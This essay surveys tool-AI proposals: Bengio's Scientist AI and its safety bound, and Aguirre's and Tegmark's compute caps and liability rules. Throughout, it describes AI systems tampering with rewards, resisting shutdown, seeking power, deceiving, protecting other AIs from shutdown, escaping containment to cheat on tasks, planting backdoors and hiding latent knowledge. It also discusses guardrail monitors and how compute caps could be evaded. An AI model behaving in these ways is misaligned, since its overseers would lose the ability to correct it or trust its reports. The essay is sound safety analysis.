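# Tool AI as a policy goal: Bengio's Scientist AI, Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human" and Tegmark's case against AGI

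## What is tool AI, and what do its new advocates want to leave out?

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that people use and control and that does not pursue goals of its own, such as a program that plans driving routes. The term dates from 2012, and since late 2024 Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Yoshua Bengio have built a policy argument on it. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Aguirre, also a physicist, co-founded the institute with him. Bengio is a Turing Award winner and the most-cited AI researcher in the world. All three argue that society can have most of what it wants from AI without building general-purpose systems that act on their own.

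Tool AI's new advocates differ in how much they claim it can do. Tegmark, in the essay *The Hopium Wars*, writes that tool AI can do almost everything people are currently excited about using AI for. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, says "nearly all". In the 2025 reworking of that essay, Aguirre adds that cures for some diseases would take longer to arrive, and calls this a real cost. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, claim only "many of the benefits".

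### Agents, tools and oracles

An agent observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve goals. A chess program is a small-scale agent that reads the board and picks moves that lead towards a win. These authors worry about agents that could plan and carry out almost any task a person can do. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building them.

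Reinforcement learning is a standard way to make an agent. Developers let a system try things, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the system to collect as much reward as it can over time. But a score never captures everything developers want, so a system that gets very good at raising it may do so in ways they would have forbidden had they thought of them. In the extreme case, which researchers call reward tampering, the system gains control of the mechanism that assigns the reward. It can then give itself the maximum, and it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Even without tampering, a capable agent may try to stay in operation and acquire resources, whatever its developers intended, because both are useful for almost any goal.

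An AI system can also acquire goals by imitation, so a chatbot that only produces text is not automatically a tool. A language model learns by predicting how human-written text continues. The people who wrote the text had goals, and some of them were lying, so a model that imitates them well may reproduce goal-seeking and deception that nobody asked for.

An oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to questions. Holden Karnofsky, who first proposed tool AI, took care to distinguish it from an oracle, although the two sound similar.

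### Karnofsky's route planner

In May 2012 Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI far more intelligent than humans. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it. Karnofsky understood the institute to be arguing that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and would reshape the world to maximise it. The outcome for humans would then depend on writing a function they could live with. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute did its best and 100 highly qualified people checked the work. Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer option.

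The example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The user decides whether to take it, and can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program has no incentive to trick anyone into accepting the route, because nothing it is trying to maximise depends on the user's choice.

Karnofsky argued more generally that a tool and an agent can begin with the same calculation of which action would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely intermediate effects and the other options that scored well. If gathering more data is the best way to raise P, the tool reports that and leaves the gathering to people. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky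 thought the two would probably be separable in AGI because they were in nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent on air, but it could just as easily have listed its top answers with a score beside each.

Karnofsky's tool differed from the oracles people discussed at the time because it had no wishes and so didn't need to be confined. Writers pictured an oracle either as an agent with its own utility function, kept in a box under human guard, or as an agent whose designers had somehow given it a wish to be helpful.

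The proposal drew strong objections from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied for the institute in 2012, and from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had written a long critique by 2016.

Karnofsky predicted that AGI would work as a tool unless someone deliberately made it an agent. By 2024 companies were trying to do that, so the later authors argue that society has to choose tools and perhaps enforce that choice. Karnofsky also wanted a tool that was itself an AGI, whereas Tegmark and Aguirre use "AGI" to name what they think should not be built.

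### The revival

In *The Hopium Wars*, published in October 2024, Tegmark argued against the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly to gain a lead over rivals such as China. Tegmark called this a suicide race, arguing that AGI would probably arrive before anyone knew how to control it and that both sides would then lose. The essay ends by proposing tool AI as the alternative. On 12 November, Tegmark told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that AGI was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" (Nextgov, *'Team Human' vs. AI*, 2024).

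In February 2025 Bengio's group proposed a technical design called Scientist AI, a system that explains data and estimates probabilities. On 5 March Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, which grew out of the November 2023 essay that had already called for hard limits on the computation used for AI. On 3 June LawZero (2025) announced its founding as a Montréal nonprofit led by Bengio, with more than 15 researchers working on Scientist AI. The Future of Life Institute was among its early donors.

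The three lines of work are therefore connected. Bengio's group also credits Tegmark and the researcher David Krueger with the framework behind its account of agency. Bengio, Aguirre and Tegmark still differ on what counts as a tool.

### Where each author draws the line

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three "pillars": intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is knowledge plus the ability to reason with it. Affordances are a system's means of acting on the world, which a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, lacks. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. The chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to fit its probabilities to the data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers make it count one category twice as heavily as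 another. By this standard, a language model trained only to predict text is not goal-directed either, but it usually becomes so when developers then reward it for answers that people like.

On this account, dangerous agency needs all three pillars, so removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps intelligence but removes goal-directedness. It also limits affordances to reporting probabilities as a second safeguard, because agency comes in degrees and some goal-directedness might remain. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the result to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

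Bengio's group wants to leave goals out of the trained model, but it does not rule out action by a larger system that contains the model. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that their Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true, can form part of an agentic system. Any agency would then be in the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model, which people can read and audit. They distinguish their work from older research on oracles, which tried to contain a finished superintelligence, and aim for a system that never develops preferences. Karnofsky made much the same complaint about oracles in 2012.

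However, Karnofsky's 2012 tool ranks actions by how well they serve some parameter, while the Predictor estimates whether statements are true. The 2025 paper lists something close to Karnofsky's first step as a hazard, because a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers.

Aguirre uses a different set of three properties. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre locates the danger in systems that are high in all three, and suggests reading AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". Systems with only one of the properties are the least risky, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (highly capable). Systems with two are more useful but riskier,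 and need serious management, though they can still be tools. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and an AGI to a pet tiger, because both are unsafe but only the tiger is inherently so.

Aguirre's three properties do not include goals, and Bengio's do not include generality. An inspector can check whether a system books flights without asking anyone first, but it is much harder to establish whether the system prefers some outcomes to others. Aguirre himself calls it enormously difficult to know a system's inner goals from the outside. A law needs criteria that someone can check, so it makes sense that Aguirre, who has a legal programme, chose autonomy. However, a system with bad goals and no autonomy can meet his criteria.

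Aguirre partly makes up for this by also asking for control. He wants people to make the key decisions, and wherever a system does act by itself, he wants its makers to quantify the probability of failure and justify their estimate. He also concedes that the three properties are hard to separate, since increasing any one of them a lot tends to increase the others. In particular, it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

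Tegmark gives the shortest definition of tool AI in *The Hopium Wars*: "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". The definition doesn't restrict how the system works internally. Tegmark argues that today's military AI qualifies because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. AGI is excluded only because nobody yet knows how to control it, so a company that solved that problem could sell its AGI as a tool.

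A lot therefore depends on what "control" means. The essay calls for quantitative guarantees like those regulators require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. In Lisbon, Nextgov reported, Tegmark sketched one way to get them. Humans would write a specification, and a powerful but untrusted AI would write the tool and a mathematical proof that the tool meets the specification. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people would not need to understand how the AI had done the work. But the proof would not catch mistakes in the specification itself.

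A year later Tegmark had moved close to Aguirre's position. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a summary of a talk he gave, he listed domain intelligence, generality and autonomy as AI's "superpowers" and counted controllable systems with one or two of them as tools.

### Three systems under the three definitions

The table applies each test to a program that predicts protein shapes, a self-driving car, and a system that answers questions on any subject at expert level or above. The third row uses Tegmark's 2024 wording.

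| What makes it a tool | Protein-structure predictor | Self-driving car | General question-answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no goals of its own (Bengio's group) | Yes | No, but perhaps safe enough | Depends on its training |
| It lacks high autonomy, generality or intelligence (Aguirre) | Yes | Yes, because it is narrow | Yes, while it stays passive |
| People can control it (Tegmark) | Yes | Yes | Not until someone shows how |

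The advocates rely heavily on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein predictor, which is an easy case of tool AI. It takes a protein's sequence and returns a predicted structure, and a biologist decides what to do with it. Aguirre notes that it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. Tegmark's first example of tool AI's promise in his essay is AlphaFold's Nobel Prize.

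Bengio, Aguirre and Tegmark disagree mostly about what to call self-driving cars, and none of them wants to ban them. Such a car senses, plans and acts to reach a destination, so Bengio and colleagues class it as a narrow agent. They accept that such a system might operate safely if its abilities are limited enough, preferably with Scientist AI checking its actions. Tegmark calls it a tool. Aguirre would leave it under existing self-driving car regulation, though he also points out that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to handle rare situations reliably. A very dependable car may therefore be less narrow than it looks.

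The definitions conflict over a question-answerer that outperforms human experts in every field but does nothing except print answers. Aguirre lists passive "oracles" among the systems that society can keep. Tegmark's 2024 essay defines AGI as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at human level or better, without requiring autonomy. Read literally, that definition makes the question-answerer an AGI, which has to wait until someone can control it. But the machine has only two of the three "superpowers" in the later definition, so it could count as a tool.

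Bengio's group gives little weight to whether a system only prints text, because even a system on a sealed computer can affect the world through the people who read its output. If its developers trained it to imitate humans and then rewarded it for answers that users liked, it may have preferences about what those readers do next, and it can act on those preferences through its answers. A Scientist AI could take the same questions through the same interface and, if the design works, have no such preferences. The difference would come from how the developers trained the two systems, and a user could not detect it by reading a few answers.

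## How would Scientist AI work, and what has been shown about its safety?

Today's language models are trained first to imitate human text and then, through rewards, to give answers that people like. Bengio's group designed Scientist AI to avoid both stages because they can give a model unintended goals. In the second stage, developers may choose a bad reward. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that even when developers reward exactly what they want, the model may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour in testing but different behaviour after release.

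It is hard to tell which training stage causes a given piece of bad behaviour. In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio pointed to "peer-preservation", in which AI systems disobey instructions in order to save other AIs from shutdown. He blames imitation, because humans habitually protect others like themselves and the behaviour earns the system no obvious reward. That seems plausible, though it relies on the lack of a better explanation. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, describes agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, which looks more like a result of rewards.

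### A weighted average of theories

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The inference machine gives each theory a weight and averages their answers instead of relying only on the best theory.

The weights come from Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which is higher for theories that are shorter to state. The rule multiplies that prior by the probability that the theory gave to the data people actually observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each theory in light of the data. The probability of any event follows from it:

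P(event | data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(event | theory)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two theories remain, A with a weight of 0.9 and B with a weight of 0.1. They would have these weights if their priors were equal and the data were nine times as probable under A as under B. A proposed action has a 0.001 chance of causing harm if A is right and a 0.5 chance if B is right, so its average risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509. A guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated risk above 0.01 would stop this one. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.001 and allow it.

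Almost all of the 0.0509 comes from B, the theory that is probably wrong. The guardrail would block the action as long as B's weight stayed above about 0.018. But nine times out of ten, the blocked action would have been nearly harmless. The guardrail also helps only if at least one theory includes the hazard, since otherwise the hazard adds nothing to the average.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, that their system would average over two competing hypotheses because it has no drive to intervene in the world to find out which is right. A human scientist would want to run an experiment.

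No computer could work through every possible theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average. Its training objective has a single best solution, the posterior. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect more computing power to make the system more accurate and safer. By contrast, they cite experiments in which more computation made current models more prone to deception.

### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

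The 2026 version of the design centres on the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model also computes probabilities, but of the next word.

Most of the available training data consists of things people have said, many of them false. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the data so that every record is either a factual observation or a "communication act". A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records only that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the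 Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but not that the claim is true. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if people flooded the internet with flat-Earth pages, the system would learn more about the people who write them without necessarily coming to agree.

The Predictor must still estimate whether the claims are true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might explain each record. Whenever someone claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" as a hypothesis, and the Predictor must assign it a probability. The Explainer can add other hypotheses, such as that the speaker belongs to a group that shares the belief. Training then adjusts the Predictor according to how well these hypotheses and their probabilities explain what people said. So the Predictor is trained to estimate what is true even in history or psychology, where proofs are rare. When someone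 later asks a question, the system can sample several explanations, average the resulting probabilities and show the user which hypotheses it used.

The approach works only if the network learns the ordinary meaning of "X is true." Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training a Scientist AI requires some verified facts, because they teach the network the form in which to state how the world is. The network must then apply that form beyond mathematics and program outputs, to subjects like politics. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he could imagine this working well or failing completely. Bengio replied that if it failed, the Predictor would give unconfident answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1.

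The Predictor might also be confidently wrong if the factual form came to mean something like "what careful writers would say". Bengio and colleagues argue that a network that has to explain its data compactly should learn the facts instead, because one fact about the world can explain thousands of separate claims. They call this an assumption and propose tests of it, such as checking whether the Predictor gives paraphrases the same probability.

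The researchers also have no finished procedure for sorting claims from facts. They list what the procedure must achieve but leave the algorithm for later. LawZero's own examples suggest that the distinction needs work. Under the 2026 rule, only measurements, computations and proven statements count as factual observations, yet LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, and that is an inference from many studies.

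### Training that ignores consequences

Earlier researchers assumed that developers would train an oracle by rewarding it for good predictions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this approach is flawed because an oracle that maximises its future accuracy has a reason to make the world easier to predict, or to mislead people now to get more computing power later.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of past data. It can learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects never feed back into the training run that produced it. Developers may add what they observe after release to the data for a later run. However, they may not compare how well saved versions of the model performed in use and keep the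 best one, though many software companies would consider this normal practice.

The formal version of the requirement uses symmetry. If the past gives no reason to tell two futures apart, swapping their labels should make no difference to training. In the authors' example, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast itself shifts the odds. A Predictor steering the point towards +5 could push it right whenever it was below 5 and left whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot do this, because any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other side of zero. It could still hold the point at zero, which is its own mirror image. The authors acknowledge this gap in the protection and add that the property would be hard to verify by watching how a system behaves.

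### Withholding an answer

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it also has the Predictor estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If the difference is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer. In a hypothetical example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

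The 2026 guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The earlier action has a 0.0509 chance of harm. If doing nothing carries a risk of 0.001, the action raises the log-odds by about 4, making the odds of harm about 54 times higher. Because the measure is relative, a rise from one in a million to 54 in a million would count just as much.

In this arrangement, the same network answers the question and judges whether the answer is safe. If the Predictor underestimated harm, its guardrail would fail. The main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce such a Predictor.

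### The bound

Training involves chance, starting with the network's random initial weights, so one recipe could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They prove that at every step of training:

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

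Suppose all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce are sorted into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band.

Nobody has measured either factor, so these numbers are only illustrative. If at most one in a trillion Predictors in any band were dangerous, and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a billion. If training could make them a trillion times more common, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking that both factors are small.

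The argument about R_shell is that serious harm would require many errors that all fit together. The example given is a mental-health chatbot whose every reply has to pass the guardrail. To severely harm 100 healthy users, with 100 critical replies each, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20000.

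According to the paper, this figure is only for scale and the theorem does not assume independence. The caveat matters because a neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so a single flaw, such as a blind spot for one kind of flattery, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of the Predictors in some band had such a flaw, R_shell would be at least 0.01. The paper's appendix allows for this possibility and says that the estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary a lot with little increase in loss.

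Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a simpler intuition, asking what evil could come from a randomly initialised network. Such a network would probably do very little harm, but a typical one also predicts very badly. R_shell has to be small in the low-loss bands too, where a successful training run ends up. A random network in one of those bands would already predict well by luck, and it is much less obvious that such networks are harmless. Researchers can't find out by drawing random networks, because practically none would land in those bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing physicists' methods for estimating how common rare states are. They also say that experiments could refute the claim that R_shell is small but could not establish it without further argument.

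The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. If training contains no signal about harm, it can favour dangerous Predictors only when something it does respond to happens to correlate with danger. The proposed test is to take equally accurate Predictors and check whether the dangerous ones can be identified from their gradients or other quantities that steer training.

| Claim | Status |
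|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the model |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| R_shell is small | Argued, but not established for any specific harm |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Statements in factual form keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with tests proposed |
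| A guardrail based on the exact posterior would keep total risk within the limit | Assumed |
| Software can sort claims from facts | Requirements only |

The assumption about the exact posterior is easy to overlook. Each answer might add an acceptable amount of risk while thousands together add too much. The theorem also defines danger in terms of the posterior, so a Predictor that causes some hazard does not count as dangerous if the data give no hint of that hazard.

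LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". It also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. At most, that holds for hidden goals in the Predictor, the one risk the argument covers. The argument doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

### Hidden optimisers, self-fulfilling forecasts and unspoken knowledge

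A network trained for one purpose could develop an internal optimiser with a different purpose, which might predict well throughout training and distort its answers later. Bengio and colleagues reply that this cannot happen at the exact minimum of the loss, because the Predictor then equals the posterior. Short of the minimum, a hidden optimiser would need a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare according to the bound. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, and training must include enough questions about harm that systematic errors in those answers would raise the loss.

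This reply leaves the objection open. It depends on how tight the bound is, and an optimiser that went wrong on only a few decisive questions would raise the loss very little. Consequence-invariance removes one reason for such an optimiser to develop, but there could be others. If goal-directed machinery were an efficient way to make good predictions, training could favour it even without a signal about consequences.

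The 2026 design deals better with forecasts that change what they forecast. If voters trust the Predictor, a forecast that a candidate will win may come true because it was announced, and so may a forecast that the candidate will lose. A system free to pick between two accurate forecasts would be picking the winner. In this design, the Predictor answers conditional questions, such as what the candidate's chances would be if the system announced 70%. Each question has one answer, so the Predictor never picks. The scaffold then looks for an announcement that would still be correct once people had heard it. If several qualify, it chooses by a written rule that people can inspect.

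This is a convincing reply to the worry about hidden goals, because it moves the choice out of the network and into readable code. But someone still has to write the rule, and LawZero's researchers have suggested different ones. Fornasiere and colleagues mention picking the answer that commits least about the future, while Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold prefer the one with the lowest predicted harm. Fornasiere's group also says that ensuring the conditional answers are accurate is an open problem. Only one announcement goes out, so nobody sees what the others would have caused.

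A network may also contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer works in ordinary sentences, so people can ask about any belief the system can express in words. They accept that other beliefs might stay hidden, and call the problem only partly mitigated. They add that their safety bound does not require a full solution, since hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only through coordinated errors.

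*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that training alone can ensure an AI reports its real beliefs. Ward is also an author of LawZero's safety paper. In the paper's example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but not whether the sun was shining. An AI that reports its real beliefs would do well in training, and so would one that reports whatever the developers' checks would accept. They would give different answers only to questions the developers can't check, like the one about the sun. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even if the feedback is never wrong. According to the paper, its results also apply to Scientist AI.

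The theorem does not refute LawZero's safety case, because LawZero claims only that the probability of danger is low. But the safety case now depends more on the informal argument about compact explanations, since something has to make the network favor "X is true" over "the available records would support X". Bengio therefore went further than the published work supports when he assured 80,000 Hours that questions in natural language will get honest answers.

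### No trained Scientist AI yet

LawZero has published no results from a trained Scientist AI. The one experimental paper on its research list tests existing language models. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues took Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and disturbed their internal activity while they processed one sentence of a text. The researchers either switched off some activations, as developers sometimes do during training, or added random noise, and then asked the model which sentence was affected. All the models could easily detect and locate the change, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds apart. The researchers also discuss whether a model might use such signals to recognise that it is in training. That would matter for any safety test, but the experiment provides no evidence about whether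 Scientist AI works.

Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train a model with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare its honesty and ability with those of an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and data. The second approach would cost less for the same ability, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply because it assumes a random starting point.

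In early work, most of the open models that LawZero tried lost benchmark points after a little further training on any data. This will make it harder to show that the new training preserves ability. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had overfitted them to the benchmarks. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

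### What it would be for

The first planned product is a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. Bengio thinks a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent it monitors because its job is more specialised. He also thinks even a rough version without the guarantees would buy time.

Bengio and colleagues also want scientists to use the system in research, for example in medicine. A good Predictor can estimate how much an experiment would narrow down the competing theories, so it could help scientists choose which experiments to run.

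Their third use is to help build superintelligent AI more safely. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies plan to have AI systems design their successors, and that a deceptive system could plant backdoors in code too complicated for people to check. An honest research assistant would reduce that danger. It could also bring superintelligence closer, which Aguirre and Tegmark want the law to prevent.

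## What laws would keep AI a tool?

Aguirre and Tegmark both want laws that stop companies from building AGI and superintelligence but leave most other AI legal. Aguirre's plan, which he calls closing the gates, combines limits on computation with liability and licensing. Tegmark's simpler rule would require companies to show they can control a system before releasing it.

### Power, races and benefits

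In an endorsement on the website of *Keep the Future Human*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized Aguirre's case as saying that creating AGI is suicidal, that people are doing it for the enormous benefits, and that they could have those benefits without it. On the first point, Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it, so a company or country that built one would have less control over events than before.

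Aguirre defends this claim in a later essay, *Control Inversion*. He argues that meaningful control of a system requires the ability to understand it, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why people could not control a superintelligence in this way. They would be in a contest with something faster and better at strategy. Even a system whose goals exactly matched its owners' would think too quickly and in too much depth for them to supervise. And competition pushes companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions.

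To illustrate the problem of speed, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the rest of the company. During the executive's eight-hour day, each employee works 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The analogy is a persuasive argument that the executive would struggle to supervise the staff, but a weaker argument that the executive would be worse off, since loyal staff might still run the company well. The executive would then depend on their goodwill, though, and Aguirre's point is that people don't have to depend on the goodwill of a tool.

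The argument is also about superintelligence, whereas Aguirre wants to stop AGI too. He argues that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence because it could do AI research. There is some evidence for this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A doubling is far from runaway improvement, but AI speeding up AI research is the kind of feedback Aguirre predicted.

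Some companies hope that each generation of AI will keep the next one safe. Aguirre compares this to a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every handover might seem to work, but General Motors would not end up serving the fern.

Aguirre thinks racing makes all of this worse. Companies want a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual output, and governments want military superiority. If AGI absorbs power rather than granting it, the United States and China are competing only over which of them loses control first. Aguirre also argues that a race is dangerous even if someone solves control, because a country might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. That danger arises only if leaders believe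 AGI would grant power, so it doesn't depend on whether AGI would in fact absorb it.

The last premise is that tools can supply almost all the benefits. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI physicist because it already has human ones, who would gain enormously from better tools. He suggests that developers could use half of a limited computing budget for general training and the other half for a narrow range of tasks. The result might be superhuman at those tasks and close to human level at everything else. If some benefits do require AGI, people can still get them once someone can build it safely.

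Aguirre supports this premise mainly with examples, and some people would die during the wait. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could drive 20 or 30 years of growth. But Webb was talking about the economy as a whole, and growth could be strong even if a particular cure depended on a more capable system.

### Counting and capping computation

Aguirre starts with computation because governments can measure it. Anyone can copy software, but training a powerful model takes thousands of specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority of them. A government could therefore enforce a limit on computation through a few firms.

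Aguirre's first measure would require developers to tell a regulator about any model that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total or runs faster than 10^18 FLOP per second. He equates that speed with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of its newer B200 chips, which would cost around $5 million. At that speed, performing 10^25 operations would take nearly four months.

The second measure would cap a model's total computation at 10^27 FLOP, to limit how capable it can become, and its speed at 10^20 FLOP per second, to limit how quickly it can operate. Each cap is a hundred times higher than the corresponding reporting threshold. When Aguirre published the numbers in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP.

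Developers would have to count every computation that could have affected the model's output. If a small model learned from text that a larger model generated, for example, the larger model's training would count too. Without this rule, a company could evade the cap by splitting the work among several models. But the computation used for trial models that people looked at and discarded would not count.

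Aguirre wants AI chips to help with enforcement. Each chip would sign messages with a secret cryptographic key, which would let a regulator locate it. If a signed reply comes back within a millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Chips could also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. Aguirre compares this to a phone that locks when someone steals it, and says that existing AI chips could support a first version.

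In his example of how this might begin, the US government asks companies to pause any training run that would exceed the cap. It can lift the pause if other countries refuse to do the same. Within about a year, registration and the chip requirements become mandatory in the United States. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

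### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A cap on computation limits capability less each year, because developers need less computation to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 2.8 × 10^25 in two years. About seven months after that, the computation needed would fall below 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would not even have to report the training run.

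This may already have happened to Aguirre's cap. If the sixfold rate held from March 2025 to December 2026, developers can now do with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP what would have taken 10^27 when he published it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. The cap would have allowed all of these models, although Aguirre's way of counting might add computation that Kaplan's figure leaves out.

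Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Since Aguirre's caps ignore discarded trials, a company could run as many experiments as it could afford, throw away the models and keep what it had learned about making the next one more efficient. The caps would then encourage companies to put more effort into efficiency gains, which undermine the caps.

Aguirre anticipated this problem. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, and writes that a limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable models improved that quickly. Ho and colleagues estimate a yearly factor more than twice as large.

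Aguirre's remedy is to let the international agency lower the cap. To keep up with sixfold gains, the cap would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. The $5 million cluster of B200 chips could perform that many operations in under two months. Far more than a handful of companies can afford such a cluster, so the agency would have to watch universities and start-ups too. As chips get cheaper, it might eventually have to watch individual machines. Aguirre accepts that regulators may then have to switch to rules based on capability or risk. He defends the caps as a way to gain time, which on these figures would be two or three years at most.

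### Liability and licences

Aguirre's third measure could take effect sooner, because courts already hold companies liable for harm. Normally, a victim has to show that a company was at fault, which is hard when nobody fully understands how the product works. Aguirre would apply strict liability to AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable, so its makers would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. US law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any company involved, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and criminal charges in the worst cases.

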